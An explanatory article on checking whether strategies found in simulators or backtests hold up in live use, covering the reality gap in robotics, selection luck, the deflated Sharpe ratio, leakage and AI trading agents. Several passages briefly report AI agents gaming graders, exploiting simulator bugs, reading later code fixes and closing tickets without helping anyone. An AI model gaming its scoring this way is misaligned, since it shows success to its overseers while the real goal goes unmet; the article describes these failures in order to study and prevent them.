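# Validating strategies found in simulation before live use

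## From a search in simulation to live use

A strategy is a rule that determines what to do in each situation. It might cover when to sell a share, how fast to turn each wheel of a robot, or how to answer a customer who asks for a discount. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) call it a policy. People who need a good strategy often look for one in a simulator, which is any stand-in for reality where they can try strategies out. A simulator can be a physics engine, a file of past share prices, a copy of an office program filled with invented records, or a group of AI models playing customers. Validation means checking whether a strategy that did well in the simulator will also do well outside it, before anyone's money or safety depends on it.

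### Why people search in simulators

Speed is the usual reason for searching in simulation. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, recounts how the robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk. Its simulated robots produced "years worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours", and the trained strategy then worked on the real machine without changes. Shi, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, adds that simulated practice is cheap and safe and wears out no motors. It also provides labels, because the software holds exact values for things like friction and contact, which a real robot has to estimate from its sensors. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that a simulator can also run the identical test twice, which no physical laboratory can do.

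Traders use simulation to save time. They can replay twenty years of prices in an afternoon to see how a rule would have fared, instead of waiting twenty years to find out. In office work, the concern is damage by AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools). An agent still learning to use a customer database will corrupt some records, so it should practice on fake ones. Scale AI, which sells simulated software for this kind of practice, advertises it as free of the "risk, instability, or scale constraints of production software".

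### The search loop

The search has much the same form in every field. It starts with a candidate strategy, which the simulator runs and scores. The search keeps the good candidates, alters or combines them into new ones, scores those, and repeats the process until time or money runs out. Someone then puts the best candidate into live use.

In an early example from robotics, *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used simulation to search for a neural network that would drive a two-wheeled robot, under six centimeters across, around a walled arena without hitting things. The search started from 64 random networks. It scored each network on two simulated trials of twenty seconds, with points for fast wheels and straight paths, and bred new networks from the higher scorers with random mutations, for a thousand scorings in all. This took about 40 minutes on a workstation.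 The same scorings on a real robot would have taken about eleven hours of driving, plus the time to carry the robot back to its start.

A trader's search may be as simple as changing the settings of one rule, such as buying after two falling days, then after three, then after four. AI companies run a much larger version. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, describe a process in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task with no successes gives the training nothing to reinforce. A search's trial count is the number of distinct strategies it scores before it reports the best. It is easy to lose track of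 this number, because a trader who tests an idea, dislikes the result and forgets about it has still run a trial.

Some simulators, called world models, are learned from data. A world model is usually a neural network that predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action. Nobody writes down its physics, so people can't find mistakes in the physics by reading through it.

Before the last step, a careful team checks the winner on a holdout, meaning data, tasks or simulators that it kept out of the search and uses only for checking. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), for example, an agent trains in a simulated customer-support company and is then tested on tasks from outside that training. A validation gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that uses such a check to decide whether a strategy moves on to the next stage towards live use. The rule might be "at most one failure in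 a thousand runs on the holdout". The permitted failure rate has to depend on the job. *Fifty Failures a Day* (2026), an essay from a venture capital investor, gives the example of a robot with a 95% success rate. Researchers would celebrate that figure, but in a warehouse that runs the robot a thousand times a day, someone would have to sort out fifty failures every day.

### Two scores and the gap between them

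The simulated score is how well a strategy does in the simulator, and the real score is how well it does in live use. The reality gap is the simulated score minus the real score. Some robotics papers use the term differently. Aljalbout and colleagues, for example, use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated world and the real one, and call the difference in scores the "performance gap". The distinction is useful because a large mismatch between the worlds need not produce a large difference in scores if the strategy is robust enough to do about equally well in both.

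In trading, the simulated score comes from a backtest, a simulation of a trading strategy on historical market data. Traders often state it as a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what safe government debt pays) divided by the standard deviation of the returns, usually per year. William Sharpe, the economist it is named after, describes it on his web page *Articles and Papers* as a "measure of return per unit of risk". Suppose a rule earned 12% a year in a backtest while safe debt paid 4%, and the standard deviation of its yearly returns was 8 points. Its Sharpe ratio is (12 − 4) / 8 = 1. If the same rule then earns 5% a year with real money and the other figures are unchanged, the ratio is (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125. The reality gap is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, most of the backtested ratio.

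In a simulator with no random noise, one of the controllers that Jakobi and colleagues evolved steered the robot around the arena indefinitely by always turning exactly ninety degrees. Real turns are never exactly ninety degrees, so the real robot ran into things.

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business for AI agents to run, with other AI models as the customers. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,217.93, against $844.05 for a human player. Anthropic then let a later version, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real refrigerator shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent lost money, selling metal cubes for less than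 it had paid and letting customers talk it into discounts.

These two results are suggestive, but they measure the gap poorly because the model changed between the simulation and the shop. The shop's model is also old by now, and Anthropic upgraded it for a second phase. Simulated scores have risen a great deal since. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists an average balance of $15,514.70 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after a simulated year. Real results remain weak. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days bring fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of them the cost of running the model matches or exceeds the takings. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invented their own businesses and ran them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money, although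 three of the most advanced models were in charge. However, few new businesses would show a profit after three days, and inventing a business is a different job from restocking a machine. Measuring the gap requires a paired trial that runs the same strategy in the same situation once in simulation and once in reality.

### Where the gap comes from

At least five different faults can make a strategy disappoint in live use, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

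The most general problem is luck in selection. If a search scores enough candidates, one of them will look good by chance. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares this to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then keeps writing only to the half that received the correct forecast. If he starts with 10,240 people, after ten weeks ten of them have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, even though he has no ability to forecast. When the top candidate in a search owes its place to luck, its later score falls back towards the average of the candidates, and the fall tends to be larger when the search tried more of them.

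Leakage occurs when a strategy in simulation receives information it could not have had at that moment in reality. For example, a backtest leaks if it lets a rule use a day's closing price to decide whether to buy at that morning's price. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described an equivalent in programming, where a model asked to fix a bug may look up later saved versions of the project in which a programmer has already fixed it. The signs of leakage are a simulated score that is too good for the difficulty of the problem and a collapse on the first day of live use, when later information is no longer available.

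Another problem is simulator error, since every simulator leaves things out. An omission can create a simulator artifact, which is a feature of the simulator that reality lacks and that a strategy can benefit from. For example, if a simulated battery's voltage never drops under load, a simulated robot can make movements that the real motors cannot. Simulator error matters most when it changes the ranking of strategies. A simulator that overrated every strategy by the same amount would still show which one was best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) accordingly defines model exploitation as a reversal in which strategy A scores above strategy B in the simulator but below it in reality. A strategy that wins this way often looks odd, with a grip or a gait that no person would choose, and it stops working on the real machine or even in a different simulator.

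Sometimes the simulator is accurate but the score doesn't measure what the designer wanted. An agent can then earn a high score without achieving the designer's goal, which is called specification gaming. For example, a support agent that earns points for closed tickets can close them without helping anyone. Shi remarks that defining the task is relatively simple for walking and hard for handling objects, and people who build practice tasks for AI agents told Barber and Denain that gaming of the graders was a top concern. Comparing scores from the simulator and live use may not reveal the problem. Tickets may close equally fast in both, so the measured gap is zero, while the failure shows up in complaints or in some other quantity that nobody scored.

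Finally, a strategy can fail because the world changes or reacts to it. Robot joints wear and loosen. In a backtest, historical prices stay the same however many shares the simulated strategy buys, whereas a large real order raises the price the buyer pays, and rivals who notice a profitable pattern may trade on it until it disappears. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that the biggest reason for the difference between the simulated shop and the real one was that human customers could interact with the agent. This kind of failure is often gradual. The strategy works at first and then becomes less effective, or works at a small scale and stops working as it grows.

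Separating these problems from simulator error is useful in practice, even though a perfect simulator would include the wear and the customers. Measuring today's world more exactly will correct a wrong value for friction, but it won't show how customers will behave once they discover that the shopkeeper gives a discount to anyone who asks.

### How the concern arose, and why it has grown

Backtests in finance use real events, but the market has only one history. Researchers test against it repeatedly, so a strategy can do well by luck, and a large literature addresses this problem. A robot simulator can supply any number of new trials, but its model of the world is always slightly wrong, so a large literature in robotics addresses simulator error.

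Data snooping is using one set of data more than once to draw conclusions or to choose among models. White traces concern about it in finance to 1933, when Alfred Cowles used simulations to test whether investment advisers did better than chance. Edward Leamer wrote in 1978 about the dangers of searching through data, and Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay brought the resulting biases to a wide audience in 1990. White thought data snooping was dangerous but practically unavoidable with a single history, so he devised a test that takes the whole search into account. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, had already applied an earlier version of the test to technical trading rules, which buy and sell based on patterns in past market data.

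In robotics, Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of "a near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues responded with experiments three years later. When they gave the simulator about as much random noise as they had measured on the real robot, some of the controllers behaved almost identically in both. However, their robot was simple, and they expected the method to become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

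AI agents now run their own searches, and in new settings. Anthropic gave Claude specifications for eight quantum circuits and an automated evaluator to score its designs. Working largely alone, Claude improved on the best published circuits, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. Software can check a circuit design against its specification, which leaves relatively little room for a gap between simulation and live use. Lee makes the same point about Go, programming and mathematics, where the rules are exact, but argues that office work is different because almost all of it involves other people, whom nobody knows how to simulate well.

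Much of the new training is nevertheless for office work. Barber and Denain describe copies of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal in which agents practice, and cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on simulated environments over the following year. The quality of these copies varies, and one researcher at an AI company told them that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", that is, have an AI model write the copy with little checking. An agent that learns to rely on one of those bugs will not find it in the real program.

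## Picking the best of many trials, and correcting for it

Even if a simulator has no bugs, leaks no information and scores exactly what its designer wants, the strategy that wins a search tends to do worse afterwards than its winning score, because it won partly by luck. Ten years of share prices, or two twenty-second drives around an arena, are a small sample of what could have happened, so a strategy's score on them differs from its long-run average.

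### Why the winner's score is too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in firms that estimate the value of several projects and pick the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three projects are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a firm that always picks that project expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average gap between estimate and value rises to 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten.

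Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment can never be negative if the estimates are right on average. The winner is the project with the highest estimate, and the best project is the one with the highest true value. The disappointment is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value. No true value is higher than the best project's, so the disappointment is at least the winner's estimate minus the best project's true value. No estimate is higher than the winner's, so that difference is at least the best project's estimate minus its own true value. This last difference averages zero, so the disappointment averages zero or more.

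The disappointment shrinks slowly as the best candidate's true advantage over the others grows. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of their original figures, which were too small because of an error in their simulation. For three projects with true values one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in robotics and call it the simulation optimization bias. They train a strategy on several versions of a simulator, with randomly drawn values for quantities such as mass and friction, and score it by its average over those versions. The bias is the highest average score any strategy could reach on the sampled versions, minus the highest average score any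 strategy could reach over all possible versions. They illustrate it with a person in a catapult who has landed at random on Mars or Venus a few times and must choose one spring setting for both planets. The setting that looks best from those few landings favors whichever planet happened to come up more often.

Their argument rests on the fact that the mean of a maximum is at least the maximum of the means. In any one sample, the highest score is at least as high as any particular strategy's score, so the mean highest score over many samples is at least that strategy's mean score. This holds for every strategy, including the one with the highest mean. For example, if two strategies each independently score 1 or 0 with equal chance, both have a mean of 0.5, but the higher of the two scores is 1 in three cases out of four, so its mean is 0.75.

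Muratore and colleagues also prove that the bias cannot grow, on average, as the sample of simulator versions gets larger. However, this result covers only the bias that comes from which versions happened to be sampled, so a larger sample won't help if every version omits the same property of the real robot.

A team using a robot simulator can easily correct for selection luck by running the winner again many times with fresh random draws after the search has finished. The new average has no upward bias, because the team didn't use those runs to select the winner. Traders cannot do this because they have only one market history, so most of the formulas for correcting a winner's score come from finance.

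### How well the best worthless strategy does

Suppose that a researcher backtests N strategies, none of which has any skill, and the trials are independent of each other. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how high the best Sharpe ratio will be. They start from the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which for large N is roughly

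E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. On average, one draw in N exceeds the first Z⁻¹ term. The second term is somewhat higher, and the average maximum lies between the two.

If a strategy's yearly returns have a standard deviation of σ, its average return over y years has a standard error of σ/√y. Dividing the average return by σ gives the Sharpe ratio, so the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1/√y. The best of N worthless strategies will therefore have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about E[max]/√y.

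For 100 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.326 and 2.680, so E[max] is 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 = 2.53. With five years of data, the expected best annual Sharpe ratio is 2.53/√5, or about 1.13. For 10,000 strategies, E[max] is 3.86 and the expected best ratio is about 1.73.

| Independent worthless strategies | Average best Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years of data at which the average best is 1 |
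|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

Bailey and colleagues call the last column the minimum backtest length. A researcher with five years of data who tries more than 45 independent settings should expect to find a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none of the settings works. The first few trials raise the expected best Sharpe ratio the most. It is already 0.70 after ten trials, while going from 100 trials to 10,000 raises it by only about half.

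### Deflating a Sharpe ratio

In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) turn this calculation into a test. It measures how far the winner's Sharpe ratio exceeds what the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach, taking into account how precisely the backtest estimates that ratio.

The precision comes first. Take a strategy with T returns, usually daily, and let SR be its Sharpe ratio per day. The standard error of SR is

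SE = √[(1 − skew · SR + (kurt − 1)/4 · SR²) / (T − 1)]

Skew is negative when large moves are mostly losses, and kurt (kurtosis) is high when extreme days are common. For normally distributed returns, skew is 0 and kurt is 3. A strategy that earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a lot has a larger standard error, because a backtest may contain too few bad days.

The threshold is SR₀ = √V · E[max], where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. A search with widely scattered results has a higher threshold, since its best result can be further from the average by luck. The last step is to express the distance between the winner and the threshold in standard errors and to convert it to a probability:

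DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) / SE)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a winner exactly at the threshold gets 0.5. Researchers commonly require 0.95.

The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) works through an example. A strategy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, with a skew of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. It is the best of 100 trials whose yearly Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The threshold is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79 per year. Dividing both figures by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year, gives a daily ratio of 0.157 and a daily threshold of 0.113. The standard error is 0.035, so the strategy is 1.28 standard errors above the threshold and its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90. If the researcher had ignored the other 99 trials and tested against zero, the strategy would have been 4.5 standard errors above zero.

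The 0.90 is the chance that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio equal to the threshold would have scored lower than this one did. The post reads it as a 90% chance that the true ratio is positive, which isn't quite right. The chance that the strategy has skill also depends on how common skilled strategies were among the candidates, which the formula doesn't include.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

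Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, use the same set of trials to judge the selection process. They measure how often the winner on one half of the data ends up in the bottom half of the candidates on the other. The procedure is:

1. Put the returns of all N strategies side by side, with one column per strategy and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks of equal length.
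3. Use 8 of the blocks for selection and the other 8 for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each way, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on the selection blocks. Rank it among all N on the test blocks, from 1 for the worst to N for the best, and divide by N + 1 to get a relative rank ω.
5. Compute λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner falls below the median. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of the 12,870 splits in which λ is zero or less.

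They tried this on a made-up price series of 1,000 days that followed a random walk, so no rule could predict its moves. They searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on fixed days of the month. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that did not account for the search put the chance of a true ratio below zero at under 1%. The probability of overfitting was 55%. They then added a real effect, a small rise in the first days of each month, and ran the search again. The best Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

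Pure luck should give a value near 0.5, because the winner on one half is equally likely to rank anywhere on the other. Some published demonstrations report a value of 1.0 for worthless strategies, including *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, the guide to a software package that runs the procedure. Its example adjusts 100 random strategies to have exactly the same average return over the whole period, so a strategy that did well on one half must have done badly on the other. Real candidates have no such constraint, so a value of 0.5 is already a bad result.

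The measure uses only ranks, so a winner that loses money in every test half still looks good if the other candidates lose more. If all the candidates are skilled and about equally good, the winner's rank will vary from one test half to the next, and the measure will be high even though any candidate would be worth using. Bailey and colleagues also warn that adding candidates that are bound to fail makes the winner look better. They warn against using the measure as a target for the search, because the search would then overfit to it.

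### An agent with a complete record of its trials

Both corrections need a full list of trials, which human researchers rarely keep. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) describes a system that keeps one automatically as an AI agent searches for trading strategies. The agent assembles strategies from approved components rather than writing code, and it must run every backtest through one program that records it.

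He used two sets of assets. One had 453 large US stocks, from which the system could trade the 200 most heavily traded at each date. The agent searched for strategies using data from 2017 to 2021, and he held out 2022 to 2025 for testing. The other set had 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, gold, commodities, currencies and bitcoin. For these, the search used 2007 to 2016, and he held out 2017 to 2025. All backtests included trading costs. He applied two tests: the deflated Sharpe ratio on the search years, with a threshold of 0.95, and a 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio on the held-out years. He called a strategy certified if that interval lay entirely above zero.

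In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for the stocks, 99 of which were valid. With the comparison strategies, the record reached 102 trials. The best strategy traded against recent price moves, accounting for unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio on the search years was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding all the stocks. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21. With five years of data the standard error is about 0.45, so the best strategy was a little over one standard error above the threshold, and its deflated value was 0.86. On the held-out years its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it earned 4.7% in four years, while buying and holding earned 40.8%.

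The threshold of 1.21 is close to the 1.13 calculated above for 100 worthless strategies because the results of the agent's trials varied only slightly more than they would have by luck alone.

The probability of overfitting for this search was 0.01, meaning that the winner ranked above the median candidate in about 99% of the splits of the search years. This is less reassuring than usual because most of the agent's candidates lost money, and a strategy can rank high among them while earning almost nothing. The measure did provide a useful warning on the 39 funds. The agent's best strategy there had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 on the search years, but the probability of overfitting was 0.80, and the strategy lost 21% on the held-out years. This is only one correct prediction, and it was based on about 20 candidates, few enough that Gencay considers the estimate coarse.

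Gencay also repeated the stock search five times with 18 trials each. Every run settled on the same kind of strategy, which trades when prices break out of their usual range. All five strategies gained between 26% and 33% on the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Yet their deflated values were only 0.15 to 0.29, and he certified none of them. The five results amount to little more than one test, because three of the strategies were nearly identical and all five faced the same four years of the same market. Buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over those years and a higher return.

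A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, searched more widely and did worse. Its best strategy scored 0.44 on the search years and −0.33 on the held-out ones. Both models are well behind the current best, so these results provide little evidence about whether a stronger model could find a real edge. The same thresholds would apply to a stronger model.

Gencay then planted a strategy that used tomorrow's return to decide today's trades, an extreme case of leakage that no correction for luck could catch. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the search years and 51.5 on the held-out years, and its deflated value was 1.00. The threshold rises so slowly with the trial count that no feasible search could lift it to 35. The overfitting measure doesn't catch the leakage either, because a strategy that uses future returns wins on every block of days. Only the list of approved components, which excluded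 future returns, kept the agent from using this strategy.

The corrections also take the backtest's calculations as given. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio when run in another backtesting program.

### Whether the corrections reject real edges

These tests can also reject strategies that work, as Gencay's arithmetic shows. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1/√years, so the ratio divided by its standard error is SR × √years, and a conventional test requires this to be about 2. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, which many investors would be happy to own, therefore needs (2/0.6)² years of data, or about eleven. Even then it has only about an even chance of passing, because its measured ratio will fall below the true one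 half the time. For an 80% chance, it needs about 22 years.

In the fund experiment, a trend-following rule that earlier research had found to work across many markets earned 55% over nine held-out years. The rule failed the test because its Sharpe ratio was only 0.49, which gives a test statistic of 0.49 × √9, or about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights had a higher Sharpe ratio, 0.55, over the same years, which is a good reason not to relax the test.

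The deflated Sharpe ratio is stricter still. If 100 independent strategies are all worthless, the chance that any of them gets a deflated value above 0.95 is roughly 0.15%, rather than 5%, because the winner has to beat the average best score of 100 worthless strategies by 1.6 standard errors. A measured Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 7.5 years of data to pass if it came from the only trial, and about 48 years if it was the best of 100. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a more extreme case. With 545 trials on record and only 139 days of test data, the threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, which was far above anything the tested strategies achieved. A test this strict will reject nearly every real edge along with the false ones.

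Gencay answers that failing the test means only that the evidence is insufficient. Two buy-and-hold portfolios did pass his tests on the nine years of fund data, although those years included a historic rise in share prices. A trader can gather evidence faster by making more independent bets. If two traders have the same edge on each bet and one makes a hundred times as many bets a year, her yearly Sharpe ratio is ten times higher and she needs a hundredth of the time to prove her edge.

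Another way to reduce the burden is to try fewer strategies. Pre-registration means writing down one strategy before looking at any results, and Gencay counts such a strategy as a single trial. With one trial there is no selection to correct for, so the threshold is zero. He pre-registered his own system for trading gold, which had gained 34% from 2007 to 2016. It then lost 13% over the held-out years while gold rose 257%. Counting it as one trial is debatable, because Gencay calls the earlier period the system's development decade, and a person who develops a system while watching a market has probably discarded some versions of it.

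Smith and Winkler's remedy keeps every candidate but pulls each noisy estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose that true Sharpe ratios among the candidates average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that five years of data add an error of 0.45. Real differences between candidates then make up 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.45²), or 31%, of the variance in scores. A measured ratio of 1.13 becomes 0.31 × 1.13 = 0.35, and the investor can size the investment to suit that figure. If the starting assumptions are right, the winner's adjusted score is correct on average, however many candidates there were. Ben-Haim asks where those assumptions should come from. One answer is a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of true values from the candidates themselves. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler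 used this kind of analysis, and so did a separate, rarely cited paper a year later.

### Counting the trials

The trial count in these formulas is the number of independent trials, but real trials are seldom independent. A rule that buys after a 50-day trend will perform nearly the same as one that uses 51 days. Smith and Winkler found that this kind of correlation reduces the disappointment. If two estimates are always too high or too low by the same amount, choosing the higher one adds no bias.

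Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) likewise uses an effective number of trials in place of the raw count. This is reasonable in principle, but the choice of count can determine whether a strategy passes. Gencay's agent made 99 valid proposals from only 22 distinct combinations of inputs, and he counted each proposal as a separate trial. If the count had been 22 and the scatter of the results unchanged, the threshold would have been about 0.93 instead of 1.21. The winner's deflated value would then have been about 0.96, just above the pass mark, although the strategy went on to earn almost nothing.

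The spread of results across trials matters as much as the number of trials. Buying and holding the 453 stocks got a deflated value of 0.97 when Gencay judged it alongside nine trials of simple rules, but 0.45 alongside the agent's 102 trials, though its returns were the same. He considers the lower figure too harsh because nobody had searched for that portfolio. The deflated value depends on the search as well as the strategy, so the same strategy can pass after one researcher's search and fail after another's.

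Some trials don't fit the formula. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* used a theoretical value for the scatter of its 545 trials because most of them had produced measures of forecasting accuracy, not Sharpe ratios. Searches that improve one candidate step by step are also hard to account for. For the overfitting measure, Bailey and colleagues advise entering only the final result of each such search, because the intermediate steps were never serious candidates. But each step was chosen using the same data, so leaving the steps out of the trial count for a deflated Sharpe ratio would understate the extent of the search.

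A fixed threshold removes the need to count trials, but a long enough search can still pass it by chance. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that accepts a candidate if its test statistic is at least 3, however many candidates came before it. By the formula for the average maximum, the best of a little over 400 independent worthless trials reaches 3 on average, and an agent can run that many in an afternoon.

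Unrecorded trials are harder to correct for, because no formula can recover them. *Machine Learning*, a paper on the website of the investment firm AQR, argues that researchers should disclose the results they discarded, and gives an example of how to do it. Gencay's design records trials automatically, because the agent can reach the data only through the program that counts them. This is easier to arrange with an agent than with a person. But his count of 102 trials leaves out those run by earlier researchers. He prompted the agent with ideas such as momentum, reversal and low volatility, which are well known because those researchers searched market history and published what had worked.

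## Leaked information, and how trading strategies fared on new data

The strategy that Gencay planted to test his corrections used the next day's returns, and it did even better on the held-out years than on the search years. Most real leaks are less blatant, but a holdout fails to expose them for the same reason. A researcher normally prepares all the data with one program and then sets part of it aside. If the program lets later information into both parts, the strategy scores about as well on the holdout as it did in the search.

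### News and prices that arrive too early

The New York stock market closes at 16:00, and many companies publish their results soon afterwards. A backtest that matches news to prices by date alone pairs a headline from 16:05 with a closing price from five minutes earlier. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured the effect of this mistake with a simple rule. The rule was to buy a stock for one day after a headline about good results or a raised forecast, and to sell short (bet on a fall) after bad news.

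When headlines were matched to prices by date in the 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% per trade over 444 trades. When Wang made each headline available only from its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. With matching by date, trades on those headlines earned an average of 1.03%, more in total than the rule's entire profit. A holdout from another year would have confirmed the false result. Wang compared the two methods for four kinds of earnings and forecast news in 2020, 2022 and 2026, and matching by date gave the higher return in all 12 cases.

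Prices can leak in the same way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, changed one rule of a backtest at a time. In their sound version, a strategy ranks stocks using information up to one day's close and buys the top tenth at the next day's open. The table gives their results for US stocks with forecasts five days ahead. Momentum buys the stocks that have risen most over 20 days, ridge regression is a simple statistical forecaster, and the transformer is a neural network.

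| Backtest | Momentum | Ridge regression | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, sound version | 0.49 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Change if it uses the whole day's prices but buys at that day's open | +5.41 | +21.65 | +6.09 |
| Change if moving averages include later days | 0.00 | +19.43 | +9.19 |
| Change if it scales inputs using the whole sample | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.38 |
| Change if it buys at the same close it used for ranking | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.41 |

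The figure in the second row is so large because the strategy profits from a price rise that was already in the data it used to decide to buy. Buying at the same close is also unrealistic, since the price is only final once trading has stopped, but it doesn't give the strategy any information about what happens after the purchase.

Each model was trained on earlier years and traded in later ones, from 2016 to 2024. This split by date did not prevent the leak, which was in how the backtest used each day's data. Most people would distrust a Sharpe ratio of 22, but a small leak is harder to spot. Scaling the inputs with the whole sample raised the transformer's Sharpe ratio from −0.20 to 0.18, which could pass for a modest success. The same change slightly lowered the ratio for some other models, so part of the increase may be noise.

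### Stocks chosen with hindsight

A backtest has survivorship bias if it uses today's list of large companies, because that list leaves out companies that shrank or went bankrupt. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Held in equal amounts, they gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index gained 17.2%. In 2022 they lost 12.4% and the fund lost 18.6%. In 2026 they gained 11.4%, slightly less than the fund's 12.1%. The bias should be small in such a recent year, because the list reflects little growth that came later. Setting aside 2022 as a holdout would not have exposed the problem, because the holdout would have used the same list.

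The list also makes anyone who trades from it look more skillful. Stocks that Wang's AI agents bought beat the index fund by an average of 1.01% over the next twenty trading days, but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%. The difference is only 0.07 percentage points, so the purchases look almost random when compared with the agents' own sales, even though they look skillful when compared with the index.

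Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, cite an estimate that survivorship bias adds 0.9% a year to mutual funds' measured returns, and say the effect is larger for individual stocks. This kind of selection can be subtle. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, point out that the designers of FinCon, a team of trading agents, considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined. A company was therefore more likely to be included if it stayed in the news during the test period.

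### A model that has read about the test period

Information about a test period may leak through a language model's training data even if every file the model receives is correctly dated. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69, where random guessing would give about 0 and a perfect ordering would give 1. For moves after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly above zero. A holdout from 2022 therefore doesn't protect against this leak, even if the strategy search never used that year, because the model's training data covered it.

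Even a vague memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show for forecasts of events in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If a forecast made without that memory gives an event a 60% chance and the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.04. Moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome multiplies the score by (1 − w)², so even w = 0.3 cuts it by 51%. The gain is largest for outcomes that were surprising at the time and that the training text covered well.

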